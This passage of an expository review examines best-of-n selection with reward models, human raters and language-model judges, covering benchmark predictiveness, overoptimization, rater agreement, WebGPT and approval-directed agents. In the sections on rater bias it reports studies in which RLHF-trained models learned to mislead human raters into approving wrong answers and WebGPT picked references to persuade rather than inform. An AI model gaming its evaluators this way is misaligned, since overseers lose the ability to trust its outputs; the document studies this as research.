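Most of the recent evidence on size comes from training rather than best-of-n. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training a language model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make its answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics but made almost no difference to code.

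### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-n results?

Measuring a full curve for every reward model is rarely practical, so most people choose by benchmark score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half the winners come from the 1% of candidates that the judge scores highest. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark, which averages over all kinds of answers, and still choose badly because it misjudges those few candidates.

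*RewardBench 2* reported a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, which suggests that such judges are uncommon. But the correlation depends on which model writes the answers and which judges are compared. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of judge mattered less and the results became harder to interpret. The paper lists both scores for 17 reward models, and the correlation across them is 0.92. It falls to 0.66 without the three models that were trained on preference data with the labels reversed. The benchmark is therefore very good at identifying terrible judges but only moderately good at ranking decent ones, which is what most users need it for.

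Accuracy also helped predict best-of-n performance in other tests on objective tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its own test gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training a reward model, and the method with the highest accuracy on pairs also picked the best of four answers most often. Neither test provides much evidence about large n.

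The way a benchmark pairs answers can matter more than the number of answers it contains. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 candidates per problem. They fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to both the judge's score and the true accuracy. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true accuracy curve. They then built benchmarks in 16 ways and checked how much of the variation in this measure each one explained.

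The original RewardBench pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by GPT-4. Scores on these pairs explained only 1% to 3% of the variation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, and solutions in the style of a language model averaged 407, so a judge could do well by noticing length or style. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step and the wrong answers came from various models, scores on a single pair per problem explained 60% to 82%. Scores from comparing three correct answers with three wrong ones, all from various models, explained 84% to 94%.

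These benchmarks also predicted best-of-64 accuracy better, though part of that agreement is built in, since the overoptimization measure comes from best-of-n on the same type of problem. Kim and colleagues warn that the benchmarks that tracked their measure most closely were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

Gui and colleagues tested the worry about the top 1% by measuring how often the highest-scored answers were right compared with the average answer. On public data with 32 answers per prompt, overoptimization was rare and occurred only in code. Their measure predicted where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well.

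They also had four reward models choose among 256 answers to mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline when given the question, but one did when given only the answers. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of 64 and had dropped 6 percentage points by n = 256. These results are reassuring only up to the largest n tested. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a pool of 32 answers can't reveal it.

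General reward models do much worse at judging personal taste. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four of them to choose among up to 64 texts in the style of particular users, on nine datasets. More candidates helped only on explaining product recommendations, where the best model achieved at most 23% of the possible gain. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks judges by how well they follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking correlated at 0.26 with the ranking by best-of-n results, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks. Both figures are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the test ranked only six reward models. If so, the difference could easily be chance.

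### Why training results are a poor guide

Some of the pessimism about reward model benchmarks comes from reinforcement learning, where accuracy is a much weaker predictor. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar benchmark scores, but training with one of them made the model's performance collapse.

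*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate judge in reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

Of the 17 reward models in RewardBench 2, the best for best-of-n was built on Llama 8B Instruct. It gave one of the worst results when the researchers used it to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which has the same Llama base but different later training. It raised Tulu's average test score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while several reward models with lower benchmark scores raised it to about 60.

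Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal for creative writing. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but they trained worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. Making the judges that answered immediately larger kept helping, even when they were larger than the writer. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The result also doesn't show that reasoning judges would do worse at best-of-n.

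### What a gold model cannot show about people

All these scaling laws measure how well a small model imitates a larger one. When the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, the experiment counted that as an improvement. Any mistake the gold model makes becomes part of the definition of quality, so a judge that copies the mistake is scored as correct. Human labels can also differ from what people want, as when a rater prefers an answer that only looks right. The experiments leave out this source of error, and Gao and colleagues call that omission the main limitation of their work.

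Imitating a model may also be easier than imitating people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the judges because human preferences are too complex for a judge to capture fully. Gao and colleagues' largest judge was half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture, so it could probably learn the gold model's preferences more easily than a person's. If so, their curves for large judges are too optimistic. This is less of a concern for Aouad and colleagues, whose judges were at most a seventeenth of the size of their gold model and came from a different family.

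Another problem is that nobody checks the gold model on the answers that selection favours. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of stories written by people. That is weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual stories a model writes when it is trained to score well with a judge. The same problem applies to the best of 60,000 candidates, which may be unlike any answer the gold model was trained on.

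Direct checks against human judgments are small and rare. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators scored 32 answers to each of 87 instructions, and 26 reward models then each selected the answer they scored highest. Benchmarks with human labels predicted the results of this test and two other best-of-32 tests better than the same benchmarks with GPT-4o labels did.

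## Human raters as judges

People judge AI answers directly when they choose between several attempts by a coding tool, and indirectly when a reward model learns from their choices. Either way, the result depends on how well people recognise good answers, including ones better than they could write themselves.

### Recognising is easier than producing

If judging an answer is easier than writing one, a rater can choose an answer they couldn't have written themselves. Many people who couldn't write a good song can recognize one, and checking a finished sudoku takes far less time than solving it.

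The gain formula supports this argument. Suppose a model's letters average 5.8 out of ten in quality, with a σ of one point, and a manager's own letters have a quality of 7.0. To match them by selecting from the model's drafts, the manager needs a gain of 1.2 points. The manager's writing skill sets that target but doesn't limit the gain. Reaching the target takes about 27 drafts with a ρ of 0.6 and nearly 20,000 with a ρ of 0.3.

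However, the formula assumes that the manager judges excellent letters as accurately as ordinary ones. A manager who doesn't know what makes a letter great may not recognize a great one.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later led the team behind OpenAI's summarization study, proposed building AI systems around human approval. His essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on the website Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is much like best-of-n, with all the available actions as candidates and a prediction of Hugh's rating as the score.

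Christiano writes that if an agent, Arthur, chooses actions by whether his overseer, Hugh, would approve of them, his decisions can be only as good as the weaker of the two could make, because an action has to look good to both. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano is optimistic mostly because of how much help Hugh could have. Arthur only predicts the ratings, so the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could, and can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. Hugh can also judge small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, instead of the final move. Christiano argues that a system making billions of small decisions, each with Hugh's careful approval, could be much smarter than Hugh and could then help him oversee a more capable successor.

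Little of this applies to an ordinary reward model, which learns from people's actual choices, usually made within minutes. It would have to generalise well beyond its data to predict what a rater would say after a month of study with a team of assistants.

Christiano also anticipates overoptimization in the Arbital essay. Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find those actions. As a safeguard, which best-of-n lacks, Christiano suggests that Arthur also make his internal decisions by asking what Hugh would approve of, so that he wouldn't try to exploit Hugh's errors.

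If a human rater is careless, Christiano expects the agent being rated to become lackadaisical rather than harmful. This fits best-of-n when the rating errors are random, because noise shrinks the gain from selection. But his expectation is too optimistic when raters are biased towards bad answers, because selection can then give a worse result than a random draw.

### How often raters agree

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the contractors to judge summaries as the researchers did, by how faithfully each one conveys the post to somebody who hasn't read it. On pairs of summaries from one model, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error. Random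 choices would agree 50% of the time.

Two raters who agree 73% of the time can both be fairly good judges. If their errors are independent and the normal model holds, their scores correlate at 0.66, which gives each rater a ρ of 0.81 and an accuracy of about 80%. If they share a bias, they can agree just as often but be less accurate.

Much of the disagreement in this study looks like noise. Taking the majority view of three contractors instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers are as noisy as the contractors, the formula for averaging independent ratings predicts about 76%. When researchers discussed cases, they agreed about 95% of the time, although some may have deferred to a colleague.

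Researchers agreed less often when the summaries were harder to tell apart. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a human-written one, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two varied samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also compares samples from a single model, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often raters would agree there.

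Training on human feedback may also make the rater's job harder. Contractors agreed with each other on 71% of pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model before that training and on 60% afterwards, though the second figure has a standard error of 6 points. Under the normal model, ρ would have fallen from about 0.8 to below 0.6. This could happen even if the raters were just as careful, because the same amount of noise lowers ρ if training makes the summaries more alike in quality.

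### Pushing harder on the summaries

To test different judges, Stiennon and colleagues used each one to select from up to 2,048 summaries per post, then asked people to assess the winners. They compared their reward models, which were trained on human choices, with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer summaries to choose from and at a much lower level, then fell much faster.

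The study's best-known decline came from reinforcement learning, where moderate training against an early reward model improved the summaries but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In its account of the project, OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. One summary from a heavily trained model turned a polite question about taking up gymnastics at 28 into an ungrammatical rant with swearing.

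Most readers would reject that summary at a glance, and the researchers discovered the decline only by asking people. The decline therefore shows that a reward model failed to predict human judgement, and is little evidence of whether people approve of bad answers.

On ordinary summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of the later reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, the same rate as individual contractors. Groups of at least three contractors reached 84%. A reward model learns from many raters, so it can average out some of their noise, but it also learns any bias they share.

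### WebGPT

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues came closer in *WebGPT* to testing whether selection can outperform the people who supply the judgements. They trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrators in searching the web and then writing a paragraph-length answer, with quotations from the pages as references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons picked the best of 64 answers.

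Raters preferred the selected answers to the model's unselected answers 68% of the time, and to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, raters preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time.

The two results for selection can be combined because the reward model used an Elo scale, as in chess ratings, on which differences in log-odds add up. The 68% preference for selected over unselected answers corresponds to log-odds of 0.75, and the 56% preference for selected answers over the demonstrators' corresponds to 0.24. The unselected model would therefore have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time, so selection moved the model's answers from worse than the demonstrators' to slightly better.

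This is good evidence that selection can produce better answers than people like the raters usually write, since a single pool of 56 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. It is weaker evidence that selection can beat the best answers they could write, because each demonstrator wrote one answer while the model had 64 attempts. The raters also had the same kinds of preferences that the reward model had learned, so any bias they shared with it would have counted as quality.

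Human raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers, and about fifteen to produce a demonstration. Finding the best of 64 answers through a knockout tournament takes 63 comparisons, or more than ten hours at that rate. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took roughly 2,700 hours, but the model could then score any number of answers without further human work.

The form of the ratings also matters. Raters could mark an answer as "better" or "much better", but Nakano and colleagues merged the two before training. This can lose information about how much better one option is, as an example in Christiano's essay shows. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. Similarly, an answer that is slightly better than its rival 99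 times in 100 and disastrous once will win 99% of the comparisons. Ratings that reflect how bad the disaster is would avoid this.

### When a rater cannot tell the best answers apart

Suppose a rater ranks ordinary letters perfectly but can't tell apart letters more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. When a batch contains several of these, the rater picks one at random. Adding candidates makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent letter, but it doesn't help the rater find the best one.

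The ceiling on the gain is the average quality of letters above the threshold. If quality is normally distributed and the threshold is t standard deviations above average, this is

ceiling = σ × φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of letters above it. The numerator comes from averaging x over the upper tail, because the integral of x·φ(x) from t upwards is φ(t). At a t of 1.5, the ceiling is 0.1295/0.0668, or 1.94σ.

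| n | Gain with a perfect judge, in σ | Gain with this rater, in σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

A perfect judge reaches 1.94σ with about 24 candidates, but this rater can't exceed it even with a million. If the threshold were one standard deviation above average, the rater's ceiling would be 1.53σ, which a perfect judge reaches with 10 candidates. If it were two standard deviations above average, the ceiling would be 2.37σ, which a perfect judge reaches with about 70.

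The usual tests would barely detect the problem. This rater's scores have a ρ of 0.99 and order 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because two random letters are rarely both above the threshold. To expose it, we would have to test the rater on pairs of excellent letters, where their accuracy is 50%.

Adding raters who stop telling letters apart at the same level of quality doesn't raise the ceiling on selection. Adding a single rater who is more discerning can, because if the others give every excellent letter the same mark, that rater's marks determine which one is selected. Real raters probably lose their discrimination gradually rather than at a fixed threshold, in which case the gain would slow without stopping completely.

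The ceiling also limits how well Christiano's overseer can judge, but not how well the overseer can write. Even with this threshold, the manager whose letters are 1.2 standard deviations above the model's average could still get a better letter by selecting one than by writing one, but a manager whose letters are 2.5 standard deviations above that average could not.

### Length, confidence and agreement

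The contractors in the summarization study tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models learned to write close to the maximum length. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for length, the figure fell to about 65%, so length explained some, but not most, of the improvement.

The reward model favored length more than the people who trained it did. Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people preferred the new versions. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit made the summary longer and 76% of the time when it made it shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also scored the edited version higher 89% of the time for longer edits, but only 63% to 66% of the time for shorter ones (the figure varies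 within the paper). Edits that add missing information may be bigger improvements than edits that cut words, so the gap in people's preferences may not be entirely due to bias.

Even a mild bias can have a large effect on the winner. Suppose a rater judges quality perfectly but treats one extra standard deviation of length as worth half a standard deviation of quality, when length makes no difference to quality. Then ρ is 0.89, and the best of 100 letters gains 2.24σ in quality instead of 2.51σ. The winner is also 1.1 standard deviations longer than average. If readers dislike letters beyond a certain length, selecting from more letters can lower quality.

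Raters also overvalue features other than length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers because of their style. Hosking and colleagues found this with assertive answers, Sharma and colleagues with answers that flatter or agree with the user, and Kabir and colleagues with wordy ones. In a related fault, WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. Nakano and colleagues saw this as an early sign that the model was choosing references to convince raters instead of weighing the evidence fairly.

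However, a surprising preference isn't always a mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues tested summaries of news articles, contractors preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written highlights used as the standard, even after an adjustment for length. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where this preference was strongest. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the article in 10, so the contractors had noticed real faults.

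### Training for approval makes rating harder

Wen and colleagues also tested how well people judge a model that has been trained to win their approval. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a short program. They judged the models' answers before and after reinforcement learning on signals that imitated human approval. After the training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

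Raters also made more mistakes. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31% to 46% on programs. On the passages, it rose from 41% to 48% with one training signal and from 43% to 59% with another. Raters spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers trained models on correctness itself, those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

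The important figure for best-of-n is the false-accept rate, which rose from 30% to 48% on programs. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its tries and a rater accepts every correct program, this rise lowers the precision limit from 27% to 19%.

The experiment used reinforcement learning, which changes how a model writes, so its results don't carry over directly to best-of-n. But the candidates in best-of-n often come from a model already trained on human approval, which makes them harder for the rater to judge.

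The raters' errors on programs were also far from independent. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct and 0.63 with one another's ratings. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two raters would have been 0.49 squared, or 0.24. Because they shared mistakes, averaging an unlimited number of raters would only raise the correlation with correctness to 0.49/√0.63, or 0.62. Many of them checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so they could all miss the fault in a program that failed only on unusual inputs.

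The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues worked under tight time limits and checked answers from small models. More time or expertise might have reduced their errors, but the study did not test how much.

### Picking the best of many ideas

Companies faced the same problem long before language models. A film studio, for example, may consider hundreds of plot summaries and develop only a few. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that most organisations would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 decent ones. They list four things that determine the quality of the chosen idea: the number of ideas (n), their average quality, how much that quality varies (σ), and how well the group can judge them (ρ).

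One laboratory study compared two ways of organising a group: working together throughout, and working alone first and then together. To measure the quality of each idea, the researchers collected about 20 online ratings and asked roughly 40 consumers whether they would buy a product based on it.

The groups whose members started alone generated about three times as many ideas in the same time as the other groups, and their ideas were better on average. They were also better at picking out their best ideas, though neither kind of group was good at it. Ideas that built on an earlier idea were worse on average, which goes against the usual advice for brainstorming and favours independent draws, at least for people.

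When judgement is this weak, having more ideas helps less than it seems. If a group's ρ is 0.3, going from 10 ideas to 30 raises the expected quality of its choice by only 0.15σ. Raising the average quality of all the ideas by 0.15σ would help just as much, with only 10 to read. Girotra and colleagues add that the value of a raw idea is very uncertain, which is one reason organisations usually invest in several ideas before settling on one. The equivalent in best-of-n is to keep a shortlist and judge it again more carefully.

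### Helping the rater with AI

If raters miss flaws because they lack time or knowledge, an AI system might point the flaws out. Christiano's proposals depend heavily on this kind of help. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would consider best upon reflection. Reflection alone may not be enough if the action's merits depend on something only the AI understands. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he hopes the AI can explain what the operator doesn't understand. AI systems would need to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and their explanations would have to be rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. With help from similar systems, the overseer could then evaluate an agent's proposals as if the overseer were as smart as the agent.

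WebGPT's references were a simple form of such help. Checking whether a quotation supports a claim is easier than investigating the claim from scratch, and Nakano and colleagues say it also makes raters agree more often. But the model chose the quotations itself, so it could win approval by leaving out evidence against its answer. Raters still found subtle fabrications hard to spot. One proposed remedy is debate, in which models present evidence for and against a claim.

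By 2024, researchers had tried several kinds of assistance for human raters, including written critiques, debates and automatically generated tests. Wen and colleagues cite some of this work, including *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by McAleese and colleagues, but note that most of it had not tested assistance on subtle, misleading errors. The exception they give is a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues.

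The most important test of a critic in best-of-n selection is whether it helps the human rater distinguish between answers that already look excellent. A critic that finds only obvious mistakes will improve average accuracy, but it won't raise the limit on selection, because the top-scored answer is unlikely to contain such mistakes. A critic may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, or persuade the rater to reject a good one.

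### Can selection outrun the rater?

Best-of-n selection with a judge trained on human ratings can probably produce better answers than the raters could write themselves, up to a point. In the WebGPT results, a model went from worse than its demonstrators to slightly better when a judge that had learned from similar people selected its answers. A rater can recognize that one answer is better than the others without knowing how to write it. A reward model can also average out the noise in many raters' judgments and compare more candidates than any person has time to read.

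Generating more candidates may not help much when a human picks the best one, because the rater has to notice what makes one answer better than another. Most of what matters in a letter is on the page, but a rater who runs a few simple tests on a program can miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs. Raters can also miss a false claim that comes with a plausible reference. In such cases, more candidates produce more answers that look right to the rater, without helping the rater choose the one that is right.

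I therefore expect selection to beat a rater's own work by a modest margin on many writing tasks, and by much less where correctness depends on facts or reasoning that the rater can't check in the time available. Experiments with models from 2020 to 2024 can't show how far this holds for much more capable systems, because most of those models were not better than their raters.

In the summarization study, people preferred the summaries with small improvements about 84% of the time, but those edits were to ordinary summaries. To test whether raters have reached their ceiling, experts could make similar improvements to the winners of a large best-of-n, and raters could compare the two versions blind. If they preferred the improved version only half the time, they would have reached their ceiling, and drawing more candidates for them to judge would be a waste.

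## Language models as judges, and what extra checking buys

A language model can check an answer in seconds, but its verdicts are most useful when the answer comes from a weaker model. It accepts many of the mistakes made by a model of equal strength.

### A score or a written check

The quickest way to get a verdict is to show the model a problem and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability that its next word is "Correct". This gives a finely graded score and takes little more computation than reading the answer. Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. This takes much more computation, but it lets the model redo a calculation.

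*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on base models, which have had no training as chatbots. With some models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, filtering by the quick probability did not improve the answers or made them worse. Written reasoning helped with every medium-sized or large model. When marking out of ten, every model gave 10 more often than any other mark, so best-of-n with a large batch will have many answers tied at the top. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids such ties by having the model write its check and then using the probability of the word "True" in the verdict as the score.

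A model can also compare answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Song and colleagues found that each further round generally helped less, because the surviving wrong answers are increasingly those that fool the judge.

### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues measure a judge's value by the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting by the judge's scores, minus their accuracy before. In their example, a model gives five answers to a question about babysitting pay, and three are correct, so accuracy starts at 60%. The judge accepts three answers, two of which are correct, so accuracy rises to 67% and the gap is 7 percentage points. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap on a single problem is the precision limit minus p.

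The gap was measured on GSM8K using Qwen-2 models of four sizes, each of which judged the others' answers by giving written reasoning and a mark. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model that wrote the answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
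| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The largest judge improved the smallest model's answers by 21.6 points and its own by only 2.3, partly because a model that already gets most problems right has less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap on each problem by the answering model's error rate on it. When models judged their own answers with written marks, this relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of their training compute. The plain gap showed no such trend.

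Checking is not always easier than solving. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't confirm it either. Even a simple check helps only if the model can carry it out. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is simple, models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing, while filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

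Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division with 37 models. Judges helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with general or scientific knowledge. They also helped less with matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because there is no shortcut for checking a product, although multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results is one. A model benefits from this shortcut only if it uses it.

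### Hard problems and plausible mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. On harder problems, the judges rejected more of the correct answers. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct answer.

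The share of wrong answers a judge accepted depended mainly on which model had written them and had no clear relation to problem difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. Weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from there.

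Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and the judge accepts every correct answer. The precision limit is 76% if the judge accepts 32% of wrong answers, but 55% if it accepts 83% of them.

A fixed judge therefore helps weaker models more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's open model Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

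### Picking from its own answers

In the simplest setup, the model that wrote the candidates also chooses among them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, made eight attempts at each problem and then picked one. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

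When at least one attempt was correct, the model picked a correct one 77% of the time. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the possible gain, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. A random pick would therefore have been correct on about 63% of the problems that had a correct attempt. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Majority voting did not solve the selection problem.

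Jain concludes that the shortfall widens as models improve, because the stronger of the two models had the larger shortfall. Two models are too few to establish that. The evidence on outside judges is also limited. Compared with self-selection, using a stronger model from another developer as the judge raised the score by 3.5 points, and using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, those differences amount to three more correct answers and two fewer.

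Lu and colleagues studied the same question with much more data, comparing how well models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Models gained least from judging themselves and most from a judge in another family. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The better a model was at solving problems, the more of its own wrong answers it tended to accept.

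One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another likely reason is that a judge that solves the problem again tends to repeat its own mistake. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, though those models may also be closer to the judges in strength.

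This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that larger models gained relatively more from judging their own answers, but they tested older base models. Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen models to reason made them worse at judging their own answers and better at judging answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues measured this with verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. Across 144 pairs of models, it predicted well which pairs improved most when the solver kept drawing answers, up to ten, until the verifier accepted one. It is less suitable for forecasting accuracy because it pools the accepted answers from all problems. Most of those come from easy problems, but a user needs one answer to every problem.

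Training a model on its own filtered answers soon stops helping. Song and colleagues found that the gain from filtering fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. The model's accuracy on a single answer rose, but the chance that at least one of many samples was correct fell, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare correct answers.

### Larger judges, longer checks and tools

A larger judge doesn't always improve selection. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o also had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when judging answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. With either judge, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose by at most about 10 points. Newer judges' accuracy may level off higher, but they also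 have to judge newer models' answers.

Longer reasoning can be worth more than size. Zhang and colleagues had various judges choose among up to 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems, with these results:

| Judge | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B reward model that only outputs a score | 54.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written check | 53.0% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, long written check | 70.0% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
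| Qwen3-4B, trained to check with tools | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |

A reasoning model with 4 billion parameters beat a reward model with 70 billion by 17 points at n = 128. The tool-using judge starts from the same small model but can run Python to test calculations. It checks each solution forward from the premises to the conclusion and backward from the answer to the problem's conditions. Of the four judges, only this one kept clearly benefiting from extra candidates up to n = 128. Its 7-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because Zhang and colleagues also trained it on about 65,000 examples of checking mathematics.

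Tools matter even more when the judge lacks the information it needs. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) used questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. One question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues, including that the first game in its series appears in a famous book of records. Finding the game means searching through many candidates, but checking a suggested title takes only a few searches. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

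A majority vote over eight of the model's attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Drawing 24 more attempts took about 560 extra tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead took only about 100 extra calls, and weighting the votes by the judge's confidence raised accuracy to 45%. With only 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be due to chance, but checking clearly took fewer calls. K2, an open model from Moonshot, showed the same pattern.

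### Why asking again can lower accuracy

A less compute-intensive way to add checking is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This removes noise, but on right-or-wrong tasks it can also make recurring errors worse. Iyengar works out exactly when this lowers the precision limit.

Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one, where k is odd. Acceptance by a single call multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T_1/F_1, and acceptance by the majority multiplies them by T_k/F_k. Extra calls therefore lower the limit exactly when T_k/F_k is smaller than T_1/F_1, which rearranges to

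F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

In an invented example, half of the wrong answers are plausible and pass a single call 80% of the time, while the other half pass 10% of the time. One call therefore accepts 45% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all of the plausible ones and none of the others, which is 50% of wrong answers. Of the correct answers, 90% pass a call 95% of the time, and the remaining 10%, which perhaps use an unusual method, pass 40% of the time. One call accepts 89.5% of correct answers, and the majority vote accepts 90%. Voting therefore increases false accepts by 11% and true accepts by less than 1%. If half of the candidates are correct, the limit falls from 67% to 64%.

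The limit can rise even when false accepts increase. If every correct answer passed a single call to the judge 80% of the time, a majority vote over enough calls would accept them all, and the limit would rise from 64% to 67%.

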